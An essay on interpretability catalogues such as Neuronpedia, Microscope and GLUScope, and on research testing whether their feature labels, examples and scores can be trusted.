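A language model writes the label at the top of most feature pages. In 2023, OpenAI's interactive paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much older GPT-2. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the research group EleutherAI applies the same approach to sparse autoencoders, because nobody can interpret millions of features by hand. The group's software writes the descriptions and also scores them. One scoring method changes a feature's activation and checks whether the description fits the effect.

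Neuronpedia's page for feature 1275, from layer 15 of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, is an ordinary example. It describes the feature as "HTML and CSS elements and their attributes", a description that gpt-4o-mini wrote at a bot's request, according to Neuronpedia. The page also names the text collection it uses for examples. The examples come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, so a feature that is active once in a million tokens would have about three examples.

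The feature makes several tokens slightly less likely, including "iros", "aepernick", "vyk" and "peare". Presumably "aepernick" is the end of the surname Kaepernick and "peare" the end of Shakespeare. Their weights are tiny (−0.07 or −0.08), and they explain nothing about HTML. For the Arabic feature, the list of less likely tokens is some of the best evidence on the page. A standard template gives both lists equal space, so readers have to work out whether a list is informative.

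The page also lists the features that point in the most similar directions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Another Neuronpedia page describes a feature in layer 1 of the same model as "attributes and settings related to visual alignment in layouts". That feature sounds related to 1275, though a similar description doesn't guarantee a similar direction. Below these lists there is space for comments. A saved copy of the page for 1275 has no comments, and no user had added the feature to a list when the copy was made.

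### A new diagram for every prompt

A feature page describes what one part of a model responds to across many texts, but not how the model arrived at a particular answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two articles built around attribution graphs, diagrams of the features that influenced each other while a model produced one output.

The features in such a graph usually come from transcoders. These are close relatives of sparse autoencoders, but they learn to reproduce what a layer does to its input instead of reproducing the activations themselves. Each active feature is a point in the diagram, and each arrow between two features has a strength:

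influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might have a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4. If the weight from this feature to one that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.5, the "Texas" feature contributes 2 to the "Austin" feature. The weight holds only for this prompt, because it depends on how the model moved information between the words.

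Even a short prompt activates many features, so the researchers keep the most influential ones, group those that seem to mean the same thing, and explain the model's behaviour in terms of the groups. One of Anthropic's figures, reproduced on Willison's blog, shows the model completing "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, Chinese and French. The three diagrams are side by side, and a panel shows text examples for one feature, with the French word "contraire" highlighted. Anthropic's article makes an argument about a few prompts like this one, and readers can open the features that support the argument without leaving the figure.

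This comes closer to a Distill article than a plain feature browser does, because someone has chosen the case and explained it. A dictionary of 34 million features is finite, but every new prompt has its own graph, so a complete catalogue of graphs is impossible. A reader who wants an unpublished graph needs a service that will run the model.

In June 2025, in its first collaboration with Anthropic, Neuronpedia began letting users type a prompt and see it traced through an open model such as Google's Gemma 2 2B. The site does this with Circuit Tracer, a tool written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of Anthropic's fellowship programme. In April 2026 it added graphs that cover attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between words.

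### Neuronpedia as a shared host

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which players wrote descriptions of what parts of a network respond to. They submitted more than 10,000, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. This was a success for the players, as Neuronpedia presents it, but it also means that they and GPT-4 were nearly evenly matched. Because GPT-4 could write descriptions continuously, the game didn't have much of a future. Lin closed the game in early 2024, on the advice of the researcher Joseph Bloom, and turned the site into a host for other people's research.

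*Announcing Neuronpedia*, the post that introduced the new version, compares Neuronpedia to biology's shared databases, where researchers deposit genomes and proteins for others to analyse. Before that, each team that trained sparse autoencoders had to build its own browser or publish without one, and doctoral students, unlike Anthropic, usually lacked the resources to build one.

By October 2026, Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of activations, descriptions and other data, up from four in March 2025. It listed 40 models, one of them under the name of a smaller model. All are open models, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, so outsiders can run them. The site's search covers 50 million entries, which is less than it sounds, because dictionaries as large as the one that contains feature 1275, one for each of Llama's 32 layers, come to more than four million.

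Users can search the descriptions for words, but this misses features that are badly described. They can also enter their own text, and the site runs it through the model and lists the features that respond most strongly. This second method doesn't depend on the descriptions, and no printed catalogue could offer it.

Neuronpedia also lets other websites embed its feature pages, so an author can put a live entry in an article. This is close to Oderinwale's proposal that authors should reuse interactive figures as easily as they cite papers. Other programs can request the same data through what Neuronpedia calls the world's first interpretability API.

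Large laboratories use the site as well. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) says that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, yet the company left the interactive demonstration to Neuronpedia. The demonstration's page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), is a guided tour of features related to safety, and it refers beginners to an earlier tour with simpler explanations. So the guidance that Victor wanted from authors has moved to the host site.

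The additions of 2026 go well beyond lists of features, as the posts on Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* record:

- In January the site added the Assistant Axis, a tool for monitoring how far a model drifts from its usual character.
- Natural Language Autoencoders followed in May. They turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences, so there is no fixed list of entries to browse.
- HeadVis, from June, covers more than 36,000 attention heads (the components that carry out attention) in 37 models.
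- The Jacobian lens arrived in July, within days of Anthropic's paper on the global workspace.

HeadVis is a catalogue in the traditional sense, with about a thousand entries per model. The others are closer to instruments, because visitors enter text and the site computes a result. In April, Neuronpedia launched a crowdsourced guide to interpretability tools, which suggests that researchers now need help keeping track of them.

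### When the standard page doesn't fit

A shared host saves everyone work by using much the same page for every model, but the page includes assumptions about how networks behave. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out one that fails for the neurons of most modern language models. In older networks, a neuron's output was more or less positive or zero, so the strongest examples were enough to characterize it. Many newer networks calculate the output from two numbers:

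output = Swish(x_gate) × x_in

GLUScope is a browser for neurons of the open model OLMo-7B. Each neuron computes two numbers from its input, passes one through a function called Swish, and multiplies the result by the other. Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. Each of the two numbers can be positive or negative, so GLUScope displays separate examples for the four combinations.

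One neuron in the last layer has weights that promote the word "again". In 67.7% of cases, its gate is positive and its input is negative, and the examples have no obvious connection to "again". In the 17% of cases where both are negative, the next word often is "again", as in "once again". A page that showed only the neuron's largest positive and negative outputs would not have shown this pattern.

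The older browsers that Gerstner and Schütze list suggest that such tools age quickly. Neuroscope, which Neel Nanda built in 2022, shows the strongest examples for neurons in a range of models but hasn't kept up with newer ones. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, from 2024, focuses on GPT-2 small. Gerstner and Schütze say that Neuronpedia was not designed for neurons. Their own site shows only a few neurons because no human could look at all of them. Anyone can generate a page for another neuron and propose it for inclusion.

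The main systems differ most in what they allow readers to do. A dash means that a function is absent or undocumented.

| System | Date | Models | Entries | Search | Link to an entry | Comments | New inputs | Download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Microscope | April 2020 | eight or nine image classifiers (the launch post gives both numbers) | every significant neuron | by model, layer and technique | yes | — | — | images |
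| Anthropic's one-layer browser | October 2023 | small language models | all features of 90 dictionaries | yes | yes | — | — | — |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet pages | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | features from dictionaries of up to 34 million | — | yes | — | — | — |
| Neuronpedia | 2023, research host since 2024 | 40 open models | over 50 million | by description or by the user's own text | yes | yes | yes | yes |
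| GLUScope | February 2026 | OLMo-7B | a few selected neurons | — | yes | — | with the published code | yes |

Neuronpedia offers the most in every column. The cost is that somebody has to keep it running.

### Will the links still work?

When Microscope launched, OpenAI wrote on the site that Microscope's main value lay in "persistent, shared artifacts" for the long-term comparison of networks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* (2020). It is uncertain whether Microscope still works in late 2026. The launch post and Distill's article on CLIP still contain links to it, but those links would remain even if the website had gone.

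Another browser for InceptionV1 has since appeared on Hugging Face. Its page *conv2d0 · Channel 0* shows a synthesized image for the neuron, the ten ImageNet photographs that activate it most, and the region of each photograph responsible. This shows that a catalogue of an open network can be replaced, though not that OpenAI's site has disappeared. The neuron numbers come from the network, so a 2020 reference to 4c:447 still identifies the same neuron in any browser that uses the same copy of the network.

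Feature numbers are more fragile because a number like A/1/3450 identifies a feature only within one particular dictionary. If that dictionary's file is lost, retraining would give different features in a different order, and the number would no longer identify a feature in any article that cites it.

Neuronpedia was running in October 2026, and its list still included autoencoders for GPT-2 small and other old models. Its founders expected some of what they built to be "killed off, or deprecated", and the game was dropped early. Live functions are the most likely to fail. According to a comment on *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, a burst of simultaneous searches on an early Neuronpedia tool for GPT-2 triggered a bug that brought down the server. The bug was soon fixed, but only because someone was still maintaining the tool.

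Distill's articles need much less maintenance than hosted browsers. They are static pages, so a server only has to send the files, and the reader's browser runs them. Anyone could copy an article from its public repository to a new address, and Goh's sliders would work as they did in 2017. The links to separate services, such as Microscope and the weight explorer, are the parts most likely to break.

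The Parametric Press, an online magazine of interactive articles, offered web archives of its articles. A web archive is a file that stores a page together with the images, scripts and data it loads, so software can replay the page after the original site is gone. This works well for a one-page article but badly for a large browser, because the archive contains only what somebody opened while recording. At one page per second, recording 50 million feature pages would take more than a year and a half. A recording also can't produce results for new inputs, because it has no model to run.

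Open code and data are a better safeguard for a browser of that size. Decode, the organization behind Neuronpedia, publishes both under the MIT licence, so anyone can make a copy. Five terabytes fit on a single hard disk, so storage wouldn't be an obstacle. Running the models for live searches would cost more, and someone would have to be willing to maintain the copy, which was the problem at Distill. Neuronpedia has paying supporters, including Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, which also helped to fund the Distill prize, so it depends less on volunteers and more on grants than the journal did.

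GLUScope has the safest arrangement, partly because it is small. Gerstner and Schütze published the site as static pages, along with the 45,734 texts they used, the activation records for every neuron, and the code. If the site disappeared, others could rebuild any of its pages without rerunning the model on all the texts.

Such rebuilding is impossible for Claude 3 Sonnet because Templeton and colleagues kept even the model's size confidential. Anthropic's page is the only public copy of the evidence for 34M/31164353, the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

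## Can a reader check a claim by browsing the catalogue?

A reader who doubts that feature 34M/31164353 represents the Golden Gate Bridge can only look at the examples on Anthropic's page. The argument for open catalogues is that looking at examples is usually enough to check a claim. Authors who print ten neurons in an article can choose the best ones, but if every neuron has a public page, readers can open those the authors left out and compare each label with the evidence. OpenAI gave this as a reason for building Microscope, and the clickable weights in the early vision overview were also a defence against the suspicion of cherry-picking.

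A reader can check a claim by browsing the catalogue only if the evidence on a page reflects what the neuron does and the reader can tell a good label from a bad one. Researchers have been testing both conditions since 2020, with mixed results.

### Can people predict a neuron from its picture?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from the pictures. Participants saw reference images that activate a neuron in InceptionV1 strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The reference images were feature visualizations in one condition and photographs from ImageNet in another, and a third condition had none. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

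Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% with photographs. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with visualizations and 84% with photographs. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for a visualization and 73% for a photograph. On the same assumption, they knew the answer in only 30% and 46% of those trials.

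This test was easy because the two photographs came from the extremes of the neuron's range. It also slightly favoured photographs, since the references and the test images came from the same collection.

Participants in the experiment did slightly better on neurons that researchers had cherry-picked for being easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't significant. This is encouraging for catalogues, though an experiment with ten participants could easily have missed a modest difference. Experts did no better than lay people, so a newcomer can use such a page, at least for this task.

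Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a feature visualization can be completely wrong. They took the "feather" unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 and built a new unit from it with a few extra connections. The new circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image, and the unit copies the feather unit for photographs and a donut unit for synthetic images. Its feature visualization therefore shows a donut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs. Doing this for the whole last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

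Nobody has a motive to manipulate InceptionV1 this way, but a company might want to hide something from an outside auditor. In ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues compared how photographs of a class and the feature visualization for that class activate each layer. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes. The similarity stayed near 0 for the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. So a visualization that strongly activates the cat unit is processed differently from a photograph of a cat through most of the network.

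Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence comes from last-layer units in one network, which is too narrow to support that conclusion. The curve detectors are in a much earlier layer, and Cammarata's team confirmed them by testing them on drawn curves and building a copy of the circuit by hand.

Geirhos and colleagues also make a more general theoretical argument. A feature visualization shows the input at which a neuron's activation is highest, which reveals little about other inputs. Suppose that two neurons both reach 10 for a perfect curve, but a clock gives 9 in one and 0 in the other. The ideal visualization is the same for both. They prove that without strong assumptions about the network, nobody can guarantee from such pictures even whether a new image's activation will be closer to the neuron's maximum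 or its minimum. This is a worst-case result, and Borowski's participants did far better. It is therefore sensible to use the pictures to explore rather than to confirm claims, and to combine them with dataset examples.

### One neuron, three meanings

Dataset examples can also mislead, because the label they suggest for a neuron can depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Each collection suggested a clear label, but the three labels had nothing in common.

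To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how it had chosen them. Some sets contained the strongest examples for a neuron, some contained the strongest examples for a random direction, and the rest contained random sentences.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| a neuron's strongest activations | 25 | 80% |
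| a random direction's strongest activations | 33 | 82% |
| chance | 29 | 14% |

On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four text collections. Random directions also produced sets of similar examples, which is even more worrying for a catalogue because nobody thinks the model uses an arbitrary direction for anything in particular. A page of similar examples is therefore poor evidence that an entry is meaningful.

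Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster. Different text collections also occupy different regions of the model's space, so each one supplies a different cluster. The annotators contributed too, and one found patterns for a little over half of the directions while another found 1.6 per direction.

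Neuronpedia's pages at least let readers see this limitation, because they name the collection behind their examples.

### Sampling across activation levels

Even within one text collection, the strongest examples can mislead. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 inputs, 600 of which do not fit its label. If its page shows only the 20 strongest, and those all fit, the reader sees no errors even though the label is right for only 40% of the inputs.

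The simplest remedy is to show 20 inputs chosen at random from the 1,000. On average 12 of them won't fit. Even a random sample of five would expose the problem 99% of the time. A better version divides the inputs into four equal groups by strength and takes five from each:

| Group of 250 inputs | Fit the label | Do not fit | Expected misfits among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongest | 220 | 30 | 0.6 |
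| second | 130 | 120 | 2.4 |
| third | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| weakest | 0 | 250 | 5 |

I invented the split between the groups, but the pattern is common, as with the Arabic feature in Anthropic's one-layer model. The grouped sample shows that the label fits strong activations but becomes less accurate as they weaken. A plain random sample of 20 would show this less clearly.

How good the label is also depends on how much weak activations matter. Only 40% of the inputs fit the label, but if the average activations in the four groups are 8, 4, 2 and 1, those inputs account for 63% of the feature's total activation.

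Researchers who use language models to describe features now often show the model examples from across a feature's activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes documents on which the feature is inactive, then checks whether a model can use the description to predict which group each of 50 documents came from.

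A sample of 20 is too small to find rare mistakes reliably. If 5% of a feature's inputs don't fit the label, a random sample of 20 will contain none of them 36% of the time.

### What the score next to a description measures

Hosted browsers often show a score for how well an automatic description fits a feature. In simulation, a language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In detection, the model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model predicts whether they fit the description.

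Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The active examples were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on active and inactive examples, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

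Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Under a different assumption about the inactive examples, the rule scored 0.880 and was no longer clearly better. But another rule, which only counts the marks, doesn't depend on that assumption and scored 0.969.

The language models don't seem to have exploited the shortcut, judging by the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. Chen's result therefore shows that a score of 0.84 is weak evidence that the descriptions are right, because a rule that ignores them can score higher, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. On text cut at random places, which removes the clue from position, one scoring model had an average correlation of 0.331 using the real descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The descriptions do contain information, but that correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation.

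A description can also have high balanced accuracy and still produce many false alarms. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and a model using its description recognizes every active token but also flags 1% of the inactive ones. The balanced accuracy is 99.5%, but in ordinary text the model flags about 100 inactive tokens for each active one.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports experiments that replaced features in one component of a language model with values predicted from the features' descriptions. Even after a statistical correction that helped a lot, the model performed no better than when the whole component was set to zero. The paper attributes this mainly to descriptions that are not specific enough, which causes many false positives. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*,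 also found that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad.

A high score doesn't show that the autoencoder found anything the model learned, either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models. This resembles the result for random directions in BERT, perhaps because text itself has enough structure to produce tidy groups of examples in both cases.

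Accurate labels can also be too vague to identify a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features in 18 layers. It could be right for all of them, since different layers may well track the same property, but a reader told that a model "uses its plural nouns feature" can't tell which one is meant. Of the 70 features that also had a note, 39 had one with a qualification such as "mainly" or "sometimes", which readers wouldn't see on a page that shows only the label.

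McCann proposes testing whether a description can distinguish texts that activate a feature from texts that activate its closest neighbours. The description "plural nouns" would do no better than guessing if the neighbour also responds to plural nouns. This test would be useful on feature pages because they often list neighbouring features already.

### Cases that the label covers and the feature misses

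The examples on a feature page can't reveal inputs that should have activated the feature but didn't.

Sparse autoencoders produce such gaps because training favors using few features at a time. Suppose one feature responds to words starting with S and another to the word "short". The autoencoder can use one feature fewer on "short" by including the information about the letter S in the "short" feature and leaving the general one inactive. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption and reports a case in which feature 6510 responded to most tokens beginning with S but not to "short", for which feature 1085 was active instead. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature that covers 95% of the tokens starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%.

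A reader who browsed the examples for feature 6510 would see words starting with S and no sign that the feature misses any. A site that accepts new text allows a better check. If the feature misses 5% of words starting with S, trying 20 random ones has a 64% chance of exposing at least one miss, but the reader has to suspect a gap first.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) automated this check in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated it. They did not use a written description of the feature, so a bad label couldn't distort the result.

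One test used a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose automatic descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) responded to a fifth or fewer, so most well-described features passed. The test excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, which together made up about 79% of the features sampled from this dictionary, and these could do worse.

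The generated texts could also have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues ran a blind test in which people compared them with the original examples. The annotators rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features rather than to poor imitation.

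Larger dictionaries did worse on average. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) likewise reports that absorption grows as autoencoders get wider and sparser. In some of the sparsest ones, the features that best matched a letter were active on only 9 to 70% of its tokens, and no other feature compensated for the tokens they missed. So a catalogue with more entries can have more specific labels but be less reliable about when each label applies.

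### From looking to testing

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Earlier researchers had often taken this difference as evidence that a feature represents reasoning, and the strongest examples on the feature's catalogue page would look convincing. But when Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into text without reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features became active across the 22 setups they tried.

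The team tested the remaining features with counterexamples written by a language model. Some contained no reasoning but activated the feature, while others restated real reasoning in different words and failed to activate it. None of the features passed all the tests. The criteria were strict, and each feature had several chances to fail, because the team classified it by the strongest effect of any insertion method. Still, "words that often appear in reasoning" would be a safer label for many of these features.

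This experiment changed the input. Testing whether the model uses a feature for a purpose requires changing the feature itself. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, did both kinds of test on GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented.

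The distinction between predicting and causing applies to neurons and also to the features of sparse autoencoders, which were meant to improve on them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, uses the example of sentiment. A feature may predict whether a text is positive, make the output more positive when researchers strengthen it, or be part of how the model judges sentiment. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

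| Claim about an entry | What browsing can establish | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The entry exists and its strongest examples fit the label | the whole claim | nothing |
| The label fits most of what activates the feature | obvious counterexamples, if the page samples across activation levels | a larger sample, including other text collections |
| The feature is active whenever the label applies | nothing | new inputs, including unusual ones |
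| The model uses the feature for the named purpose | a hint from the tokens it promotes | removing or changing the feature and observing the output |

Some pages, like those for Anthropic's one-layer model, already include part of the last column, but doing this properly for a large catalogue raises a statistical problem. If researchers tested 10,000 features that don't matter at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 would still pass. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera describes current practice as "largely correlational and ad hoc" and proposes a method that compares the model with and without each feature. The method controls the share of false discoveries across the whole dictionary and lets researchers stop testing at any point without raising the error rate.

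### Has a reader ever corrected an entry?

Readers corrected the New York Times election graphic, but there seems to be no documented case of an outsider finding a wrong label while browsing a neuron or feature catalogue and getting it changed. In 2021, OpenAI did ask the research community to help improve its understanding of CLIP and similar models.

Outsiders have found problems by running new experiments or analysing data in bulk, rather than by browsing. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders to revise the 2020 descriptions of InceptionV1. McCann downloaded a whole set of labels and counted them. Chen came closest to checking published entries one by one, by recalculating the scores displayed on Neuronpedia from the language models' stored answers. The displayed and recalculated scores differed for 112 of the 1,001 runs, though their averages were almost the same (0.845 and 0.838). All three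 corrections relied on published networks or data rather than on a website with a page for each feature.

Even if no corrections are recorded, people may have noticed mistakes, because researchers who distrust a label can work around it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, used Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check on its own labels.

Better tools for readers might lead to more reports. Benabdallah (2026), in *Interpretative Interfaces*, argues that people understand a system by manipulating it, and that explanations tend to end their inquiry. The proposed interface would let readers follow one token through a model's layers and write notes beside it, as medieval readers did in the margins of manuscripts. The project has a prototype based on GPT-2 but no results from users yet.

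Notes would help only if readers wrote them and somebody acted on them. Reporting a bad label takes a reader a few minutes and mostly benefits later visitors.
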